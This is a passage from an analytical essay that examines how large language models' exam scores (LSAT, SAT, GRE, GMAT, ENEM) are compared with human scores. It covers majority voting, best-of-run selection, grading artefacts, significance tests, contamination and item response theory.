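Voting raised the scores of the six large models by less than two points each and those of the two small models by four to five. Ku attributes the small gains to strong models typically repeating the same wrong answer all five times, which leaves voting nothing to correct. This explanation fits QwQ-32B, for which voting corrected only 11 of 57 mistakes, but not GPT-5, for which it corrected 18 of 28. GPT-5 gained little mainly because it made few mistakes.

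The benefit of voting is probably even smaller than the 1.7-point gain. In Ku's main test, with one response per question, GPT-5 made 12 mistakes and Claude made 22. With voting, they made 10 and 21, so voting mostly made up for first answers that were worse in the five-response experiment than in the main test.

ESTBOOK's table of settings lists chain-of-thought with self-consistency among its prompts, but the results have no column for it. If the chain-of-thought scores come from majority votes, they aren't comparable with scores from single answers.

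### Picking an answer with a trained scorer

Majority voting doesn't account for the quality of the reasoning, so five answers with the same mistake outvote one careful answer. Ku tried to avoid this in a pilot study with the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B. The idea was to train a scorer to pick the best of five answers based on the model's reasoning.

The training data were 209 questions from two other LSATs, with official explanations of why each option is right or wrong. For every option, a piece of reasoning earned one point if it reached the official verdict and another if it did so for the official reason. This gives a maximum of ten points, which Ku rescaled to 1. Reasoning that led to the right answer scored 0.89 on average, and reasoning that led to a wrong one scored 0.47. Ku then trained a copy of the same model to predict the scores and tested it on the 77 questions from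 April 2025:

| Method | Logical reasoning (of 50) | Reading comprehension (of 27) | Total (of 77) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 26 | 14 | 40 | 51.9% |
| Vote of five | 25 | 18 | 43 | 55.8% |
| Best of five by trained scorer | 31 | 18 | 49 | 63.6% |

The scorer was right on nine questions that the vote got wrong. Ku looked at these and found that the scorer had picked one or two careful responses over a majority that shared a mistake. Since the scorer's overall lead is six questions, the vote must have been right on three that the scorer got wrong. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. The pilot is promising but too small to establish that the scorer is better than voting.

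The scorer doesn't see the answer key for the test questions, unlike a researcher who counts a question as solved if any of five answers is right. The researcher's score would be equivalent to the share of questions that at least one tester on a panel solved.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A method that makes 20 calls to a model can score higher than one that makes a single call without being better designed. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared methods at equal budgets, measured in calls, tokens or money. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

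Self-consistency, or majority voting, with up to 20 samples usually matched or beat more elaborate methods with the same budget. These included multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. The answers became more alike with every round, so later rounds added less than new independent samples would have. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) also found that debate did clearly worse than voting with the same number of responses. In the newer experiments of *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, debate was slightly ahead on average, but its many wins and losses largely cancelled out.

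Wang and colleagues compared tree-of-thought with voting only on the Game of 24. With GPT-4, tree-of-thought scored much higher than voting even at equal cost, because the voting score stopped rising early. With GPT-3.5, tree-of-thought did considerably worse than voting.

They also replaced parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Model that proposes steps | Model that scores them | Puzzles solved (of 100) | Cost |
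|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76 | $159.87 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 72 | $33.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 38 | not given |

At the paper's prices, the cost of the most expensive set-up corresponds to 27,000 to 53,000 tokens per four-number puzzle. Using a weaker judge saved most of the money and reduced the number of puzzles solved by only four, but choosing branches at random made the score fall sharply. So the method needs a reasonable judge and, even more, a model that proposes good steps.

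A judge that works on the Game of 24 may not work on exam questions. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were right, it approved nearly all of them:

| Dataset | Right answers it approved | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 98.7% | 6.0% |
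| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 99.4% | 2.9% |

A judge that rejects so few mistakes can't guide a search well. These figures are for whole answers from an old model, and newer models are probably better judges. Still, the difference between mathematics and the verbal datasets could help explain why ESTBOOK's gains are mostly in quantitative questions. ESTBOOK doesn't compare methods using the same amount of compute, so we can't tell from its scores whether tree-of-thought beats a majority vote over five or twenty ordinary attempts.

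### One sitting, several sittings or a group

The number of samples alone doesn't determine the right human counterpart. It also matters whether anything from the answer key or the final score influences which attempt counts:

| How the model's score comes about | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|
| one response per question | one sitting |
| tree search, a vote or a trained scorer, with one final answer per question | one sitting with a lot of time for checking |
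| several complete runs, with the highest score reported | several sittings, with the best score kept |
| the best score on each section, taken from different runs | several sittings, with the best section scores combined |
| a vote among different models | a group vote |

I think it is fair to compare a tree-of-thought or self-consistency score with a student's score from one sitting, because a student can also try two methods, check the result and cross out a wrong answer before handing in the paper. But a student can't work through all 77 LSAT questions five times within the time limit, so the report should give the number of samples. The score also measures the model together with the voting or search software, and someone who asks the model once won't get the same performance.

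A vote over five samples from one model is more like one person solving the question five times, forgetting each attempt, than like a vote among five people. The samples share the same training and often the same misunderstanding, without the differences in knowledge and habits that five people would have.

Keeping the best of several sittings is common in real admissions. The Fordham Institute's *Would encouraging more students to retake the SAT narrow college-enrollment gaps?* describes an analysis of College Board data by Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, in which 54% of SAT takers retook the exam at least once. The analysis also reports that nearly 75% of four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only a student's maximum score. More than 80% of those colleges define the maximum as the superscore, the sum of the student's best section scores from different dates.

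Retaking the exam doesn't guarantee a higher score. Among students who took the older, paper-based SAT in 11th grade and again in 12th, 55% improved, 35% did worse and 10% got the same score, according to College Board figures cited by PrepScholar. The average gain was 40 points, according to Manhattan Review's *SAT Prep*, and in about 4% of retakes the reading or mathematics score rose by 100 points or more.

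Picking the maximum raises scores even if students learn nothing between the two dates, though some may. Suppose luck makes each of the two section scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 30 points. For two sittings, the expected maximum of a normally distributed score is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean. The better of two total scores is then on average 24 points above the student's true level, and the superscore is 34 points above it.

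A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier runs learns nothing between them, so any gain from picking its best run comes from chance variation between runs. On SAT algebra with chain-of-thought, GPT-5 averaged 53.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, while the students averaged 55.1%. The best of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 56.1%. Reporting the best run instead of the average would probably have put GPT-5 slightly above the students.

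ESTBOOK's main results avoid this by averaging. But the paper's significance tests compare the average of five students with the best model and prompt on each question type, chosen from 18 scores (six models with three prompts each) after seeing the results. This is much like assembling a superscore from different test takers. A matching human figure would be the best student's score on each question type, which the paper doesn't report.

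## When a score supports the claim that a model beats people

Suppose a report says that a model scored 76% on a set of algebra questions, that students scored 55%, and that the model therefore beats people at algebra. Both scores can be right and the conclusion still wrong. It depends on six premises:

1. The model and the students answered the same questions, or equally hard ones.
2. They worked under comparable conditions, and the model had not seen the questions before.
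3. The researchers recorded and marked the model's answers correctly.
4. They chose the model and the prompt before they saw the results.
5. The gap is larger than the combined uncertainty of the two scores.
6. The questions measure the same ability in the model as in the students.

"People" also has to mean the group that the human score describes, and the claim based on GPT-4's bar exam percentile did not meet this condition. A narrow conclusion needs fewer premises, so someone who only wants to know who gave more right answers can ignore the last premise.

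### A lead that depends on six hedged answers

In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) gave GPT-4 a story comprehension test that clinicians use with brain-damaged patients. GPT-4 scored 96.6%, while 40 adults without brain damage had scored 93.1% in an earlier study.

The questions came from the same test, but each adult heard five stories, while GPT-4 got eleven. The conditions also differed. The adults had to remember a story they had heard and answer within five seconds, so their score partly measures memory. GPT-4 still had the text in its prompt. (On the SAT or LSAT this would matter less, because students can look back at the passage.)

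Marking mattered even more. Every question called for "yes" or "no", but GPT-4 gave a neutral reply to 6 of the 88 questions, such as saying that the story did not specify. Shultz and colleagues gave these replies half credit. If they get no credit, GPT-4's score drops to 93.2%, and its lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.1. Shultz and colleagues report both scores, and neither lead is statistically significant.

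### GPT-5's 31.1% on GMAT problem solving

Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5, with chain-of-thought prompting, got 31.1% on ESTBOOK's 408 GMAT problem-solving questions, while students averaged 73.7%. In Ku's study, GPT-5 got 98.8% on 1,037 LSAT questions. The LSAT contains no mathematics, so GPT-5 could in principle be excellent at the LSAT and poor at the GMAT.

Results from other mathematics exams make that unlikely. GregMat's *Which LLM is the best on ETS questions?* (2025), a blog post from a GRE preparation company, reports that GPT-5 scored 800 out of 800 in mathematics on an old GRE practice test. This was a single run, and a test-taker can get as many as four questions wrong and still score 800. On Korea's national entrance exam, GPT-5 scored 82 in mathematics, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean and English Grade 1, Mathematics Grade 2... GPT-5's 2025 CSAT Results*.

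ESTBOOK's sample question for GMAT problem solving asks for $x^2+y^2$ when $x+y=10$ and $xy=21$. Squaring the sum and subtracting 42 gives 58. If the other questions are similar, a model that does this well on the GRE should not miss two out of three of them.

The other models' scores are suspicious too. All six scored between 22.5% and 34.3% on these questions. On GMAT data sufficiency with few-shot prompting, they scored between 9.0% and 14.8%, although blind guessing among five options would give about 20%. Scores can fall below the guessing rate because wrong options are tempting or because the marking program finds no answer in some replies.

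Wizwand's *Human Proficiency Exam on GMAT*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists a GMAT quantitative score of 92 for GPT-4o with few-shot prompting. In ESTBOOK's first version, the same model got 33.3% on problem solving. The page doesn't describe the questions, so this is only weak evidence for the same conclusion.

### How a length limit or a line break can remove an answer

Two rules in ESTBOOK's table of settings could cut off a response. One is a limit of 2,048 tokens, and such limits usually count a reasoning model's internal chain of thought too. If GPT-5 needed 3,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, the software would stop it at 2,048 and mark the empty reply wrong.

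Let $u$ be the share of responses that the software cuts off before they contain an answer, and $r$ the model's accuracy on the rest. The reported score is then

$$(1-u)\,r$$

If GPT-5 would get 95% right without the limit, and the questions on which it was cut off are no harder than the others, a score of 31.1% means that the software cut off about 67% of its responses.

The other rule ends a response at the first line break. ESTBOOK's chain-of-thought template asks for numbered steps, so this rule would usually leave only the first step. The answer would still be kept if the whole response were on one line or started with the answer letter.

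Neither rule explains all the scores. GPT-4V has no long internal chain of thought and would rarely need 2,048 tokens for a problem like the sample question, but it also scored only 34.3%. A line-break rule should affect the longer tree-of-thought responses at least as badly, yet GPT-5 scored higher with that prompt (54.2%). Wrong answer keys are another possible explanation, but they would have lowered the students' scores too if the students answered the same questions.

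A comparison within the GRE suggests a problem with how the program reads answers. In quantitative comparison, the test taker picks a letter, and in numeric entry, they type a number:

| GRE question type | Students | GPT-5, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative comparison | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Numeric entry | 73.7% | 33.9% |

The students did slightly better when they had to type a number, while GPT-5 did 50 points worse. ESTBOOK's sample numeric-entry question requires only dividing 65 by 10, so GPT-5's drop may come from how the answers were graded. A program that accepts only "6.5" might mark "6.5 gallons per minute" wrong. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the precise formulation and calculation that typed answers require.

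GPT-5's original scores were well below what it could do with different instructions. Telling it to write out and verify its equations line by line raised its accuracy on GMAT problem solving to 53.6%. The table-matching instructions that helped GPT-4V on integrated reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy there from 16.0% to 71.9%.

Nobody has shown what caused the low scores, but the saved responses would probably show the cause. Tang and colleagues could count how many contain no answer and how many ended because they reached the length limit, which the models' interfaces usually report. Until the cause is known, 31.1% is poor evidence that students are better than GPT-5 at GMAT mathematics.

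Failures of this kind nearly always lower a model's score, so they cast more doubt on the results where ESTBOOK's models lose to the students than on those where they win.

### McNemar's test and what it has to pair

ESTBOOK uses McNemar's test to compare the students with the best model and prompt. The test is for two test takers who answered the same questions. It counts only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show who is better.

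Ku used it to compare GPT-5 with and without its thinking phase on the 77 new LSAT questions:

| | Right without thinking | Wrong without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking | 72 | 4 |
| Wrong with thinking | 0 | 1 |

Only the 4 and the 0 matter. If thinking made no difference, each of these four questions would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that all four go the same way is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$, which is the p-value. In general, if one side alone is right on $b$ questions and the other alone on $c$, with $b>c$, then

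$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

On the 1,037 older questions, the counts were 38 and 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000001. The difference in accuracy was smaller (3.4 points instead of 5.2), but the larger test provides much stronger evidence.

The test needs one right-or-wrong result per question for the model and one for the students. ESTBOOK has up to five students and five model runs for each question. Tang and colleagues would have had to reduce each set to a single result, perhaps by majority vote, but they don't explain how. If the students answered only some of the questions, the test can use only those.

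Even a correct McNemar's test would treat the five students as fixed. A low p-value would show that the model beat this panel by more than chance differences between questions can explain, but not that it would also have beaten another five students.

Some of the conclusions don't match the scores. The conclusion that people are better at GRE data interpretation has a p-value below 0.001, but the students average 55.5% and GPT-4V with tree-of-thought prompting gets 73.3%, about 27 more correct answers out of 150.

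Scoring the students by majority vote would hardly explain this. If their answers were independent and each had a 55.5% chance of being right, the majority would score only about 60%. More likely, one of the two tables contains a mistake, or the test used a weaker model.

The SAT craft and structure result has a different problem, because its p-value doesn't fit the scores. Gemini 2.5 with chain-of-thought got 94.1% of the 636 questions right, compared with 74.0% for the students, yet the reported p-value is 0.089. Gemini missed only about 38 questions. Even if the students got all of those right, Gemini would have been right on about 165 that the students missed, and the p-value would be far below one in a million. A p-value of 0.089 would make sense for a gap this large if the test used only about 20 questions.

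### Picking the best of 18

The highest score among ESTBOOK's 18 combinations of model and prompt tends to reflect luck as well as ability. If all 18 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.1 points, as GPT-5's five-run average on SAT algebra does, the highest would on average be 2.0 points too high.

Selection also produces false positives. Suppose all 18 combinations are exactly as good as the students. With the usual 5% threshold, each has a 2.5% chance of coming out significantly better. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

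$$1-0.975^{18}\approx 37\%$$

The real tests share their questions and students, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still well above 2.5%.

The effect is small compared with a lead of 20 points, but it can change who comes out ahead when scores are close. On IELTS short answers, only the best of the 18 scores is above the students' average, by 1.3 points. Someone who reported only that score could say that a model beat the students.

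Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the model and prompt on half of the questions and comparing the winner with people on the other half. They could instead divide the significance threshold by 18, which would require a p-value below 0.0028. Unlike the stricter threshold, splitting the questions also removes the inflation from the winner's score.

### Is the gap larger than both margins?

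To generalise beyond five particular students, the uncertainty has to include how much the human average would vary with another panel. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{students}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{model}}^2}$$

On SAT algebra, the students' standard error is 6.4 points, and GPT-5's with tree-of-thought is 1.7. Together they give 6.6, not much more than the students' alone. The table uses the multiplier for five testers, 2.776, which is slightly cautious here:

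| Question type and set-up | Model's lead over the students | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| SAT algebra, GPT-5, chain-of-thought | −1.9 | ±17.9 |
| SAT algebra, GPT-5, tree-of-thought | +21.0 | ±18.3 |
| SAT craft and structure, Gemini 2.5, chain-of-thought | +20.1 | ±6.7 |
| GRE data interpretation, GPT-4V, tree-of-thought | +17.8 | ±8.4 |

The first comparison does not show who is better. In the other three, the lead is larger than the margin, though only barely for algebra. For craft and structure, the data support a clear lead that would have been insignificant by the published p-value. For data interpretation, they support the opposite of the published conclusion.

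These margins account for how much the results could vary with a different panel or further runs of the model, but not with a different set of questions. They are valid only if the panel is a random sample of the students the claim is about.

### Questions the models may have seen before

A model's training data may include an exam's questions and answers. VentureBeat describes an experiment in which GPT-4 did very well on problems from the programming site Codeforces that predated its 2021 training cutoff, and much worse on newer ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found that GPT-4 could sometimes produce the link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title.

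Researchers can reduce this risk by using questions that are new, secret or obscure. Shultz and colleagues used a clinical test that its publishers keep out of public view, and GregMat chose practice software that few people use. ESTBOOK offers less protection because its questions come from public sources.

Ku's main test, an LSAT given after the training cutoffs of all eight models, is the strongest safeguard of these. GPT-5 did about equally well on it and on the older questions, which it could have seen. Ku argues that a model that had memorised the older questions would do better on them, and reports that the two scores are within 2.5 points of each other for every large model. (For Kimi K2 Thinking the difference is actually 2.8 points, but it did better on the new test, the opposite of what memorisation would cause.)

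This comparison can rule out only a large effect from memorised answers. With 77 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 97% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed. But the new test is convincing even without the comparison, because GPT-5 correctly answered 76 of the 77 questions, none of which could have been in its training data.

Training data would still contain many similar questions, perhaps far more than any student could practise on.

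### Placing a model on the human scale

Brazil's exam authority scores the ENEM using item response theory, a way of estimating ability that takes account of which questions somebody got right. In the version it uses, a person with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P_i(\theta)=c_i+\frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates, and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing correctly. Abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference population. On a question with $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=0.2$, a person of average ability has a 30% chance of answering correctly, while someone two standard deviations above average has a 90% chance.

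The authority estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from students' answers. Researchers can then use the same values to estimate a model's ability from its answers, on the same scale as the students' abilities. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto did this for ten models on the 2022 and 2023 exams. OpenAI's o3 answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 2.74. If abilities follow a bell curve, about 3 people in 1,000 have a higher ability than that.

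They also estimated a separate ability for each subject area. OpenAI's o3 got 84.4% in mathematics and 97.8% in languages, but its estimated ability was higher in mathematics (2.68, compared with 2.32). This is probably because people find the mathematics questions harder, so a given accuracy indicates more ability there.

The method assumes that the questions people find hard are also hard for the model. Take ten questions with $a=2$ and $c=0.2$, five of them easy ($b=-1$) and five hard ($b=1$):

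| Right answers | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| all five easy questions | 50% | about −0.1 |
| all five hard questions | 50% | about −1.8 |

The estimates start from a standard bell curve of abilities, as the official ENEM scores do. A person who misses every easy question probably got the hard ones right by luck, so it is reasonable that the second estimate is very low. But a model might be able to solve the hard questions and fail the easy ones for some unrelated reason, and then the estimate of −1.8 would be badly wrong.

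### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

This calculation assumes a form of measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests made specifically for AI, explains this as requiring test items to measure the same thing in different groups. On an exam, a person and a model with equal ability should then have the same chance of answering each question correctly.

ESTBOOK's GRE results suggest that this may not hold, since only the students did clearly worse on the harder questions.

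Problems with collecting answers could have hidden part of a decline in the models' accuracy on harder questions. If a model's true accuracy is 95% on medium questions and 85% on hard ones, but the software loses 60% of its responses at random and counts them as wrong, the recorded scores would be 38% and 34%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 4.

Other studies have found similar mismatches with larger samples of models:

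- *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. The correlation with human difficulty ratings was only 0.34 by one measure and 0.25 by another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.
- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, some of the correlations were negative.

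Human ratings can differ from the share of people who answer correctly, so part of the mismatch could come from the raters. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes a more direct measure: the correlation between the share of people who got each question right and the model's probability of the right answer. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes such work as showing that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varies widely between subjects and tests.

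The difficulty of whole subjects matches more closely between people and models. Taschetto and Fileto found that mathematics was the hardest area of the ENEM for both, and that the humanities were easier. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) found a similar pattern with three older models on the 2022 exam, but it warns that human-like scores can have different causes. For instance, language models may do well in the humanities because those questions rely on reading.

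### The reply that a right answer is a right answer

One can object that none of this matters much. A model that answers 76 of 77 new LSAT questions correctly can do the tasks on the LSAT, regardless of how it works internally or which questions are hard for it. If typical applicants answer fewer correctly under fair conditions, the model is better at LSAT questions.

This is right, and the first five premises are enough to support it. The model's right answers are still right even without measurement invariance. The result is also useful to people who want help with LSAT questions or worry about cheating on exams taken at home.

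Shultz and colleagues argue that exam answers can show real understanding. They gave GPT-4 fourteen LSAT reading questions and asked it to justify each answer. It chose the right answer every time, and they regard the inferences and generalisations in its responses as generally accepted signs of understanding. For the texts tested, the justifications are better evidence of understanding than the answer letters alone, but they don't show how the model would do on other kinds of task.

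Exams leave out skills that nearly everyone who takes them already has. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told VentureBeat that a biology test won't ask whether animals are born, live for a while and die, though someone who runs a barnyard needs to know it. A student who scores well probably has these basic skills, because people usually learn the basics first. Davis was talking about models from GPT-4's time, and newer ones may have fewer gaps, but testing the basics directly would be a better way to find out than relying on an exam score.

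Ku cites decades of studies in which LSAT scores are the strongest single predictor of first-year law-school grades, and treats a perfect score as a validated sign of exceptional analytical ability. Those studies followed people, so to validate the LSAT for models, researchers would need to compare models' scores with the quality of the models' legal work.
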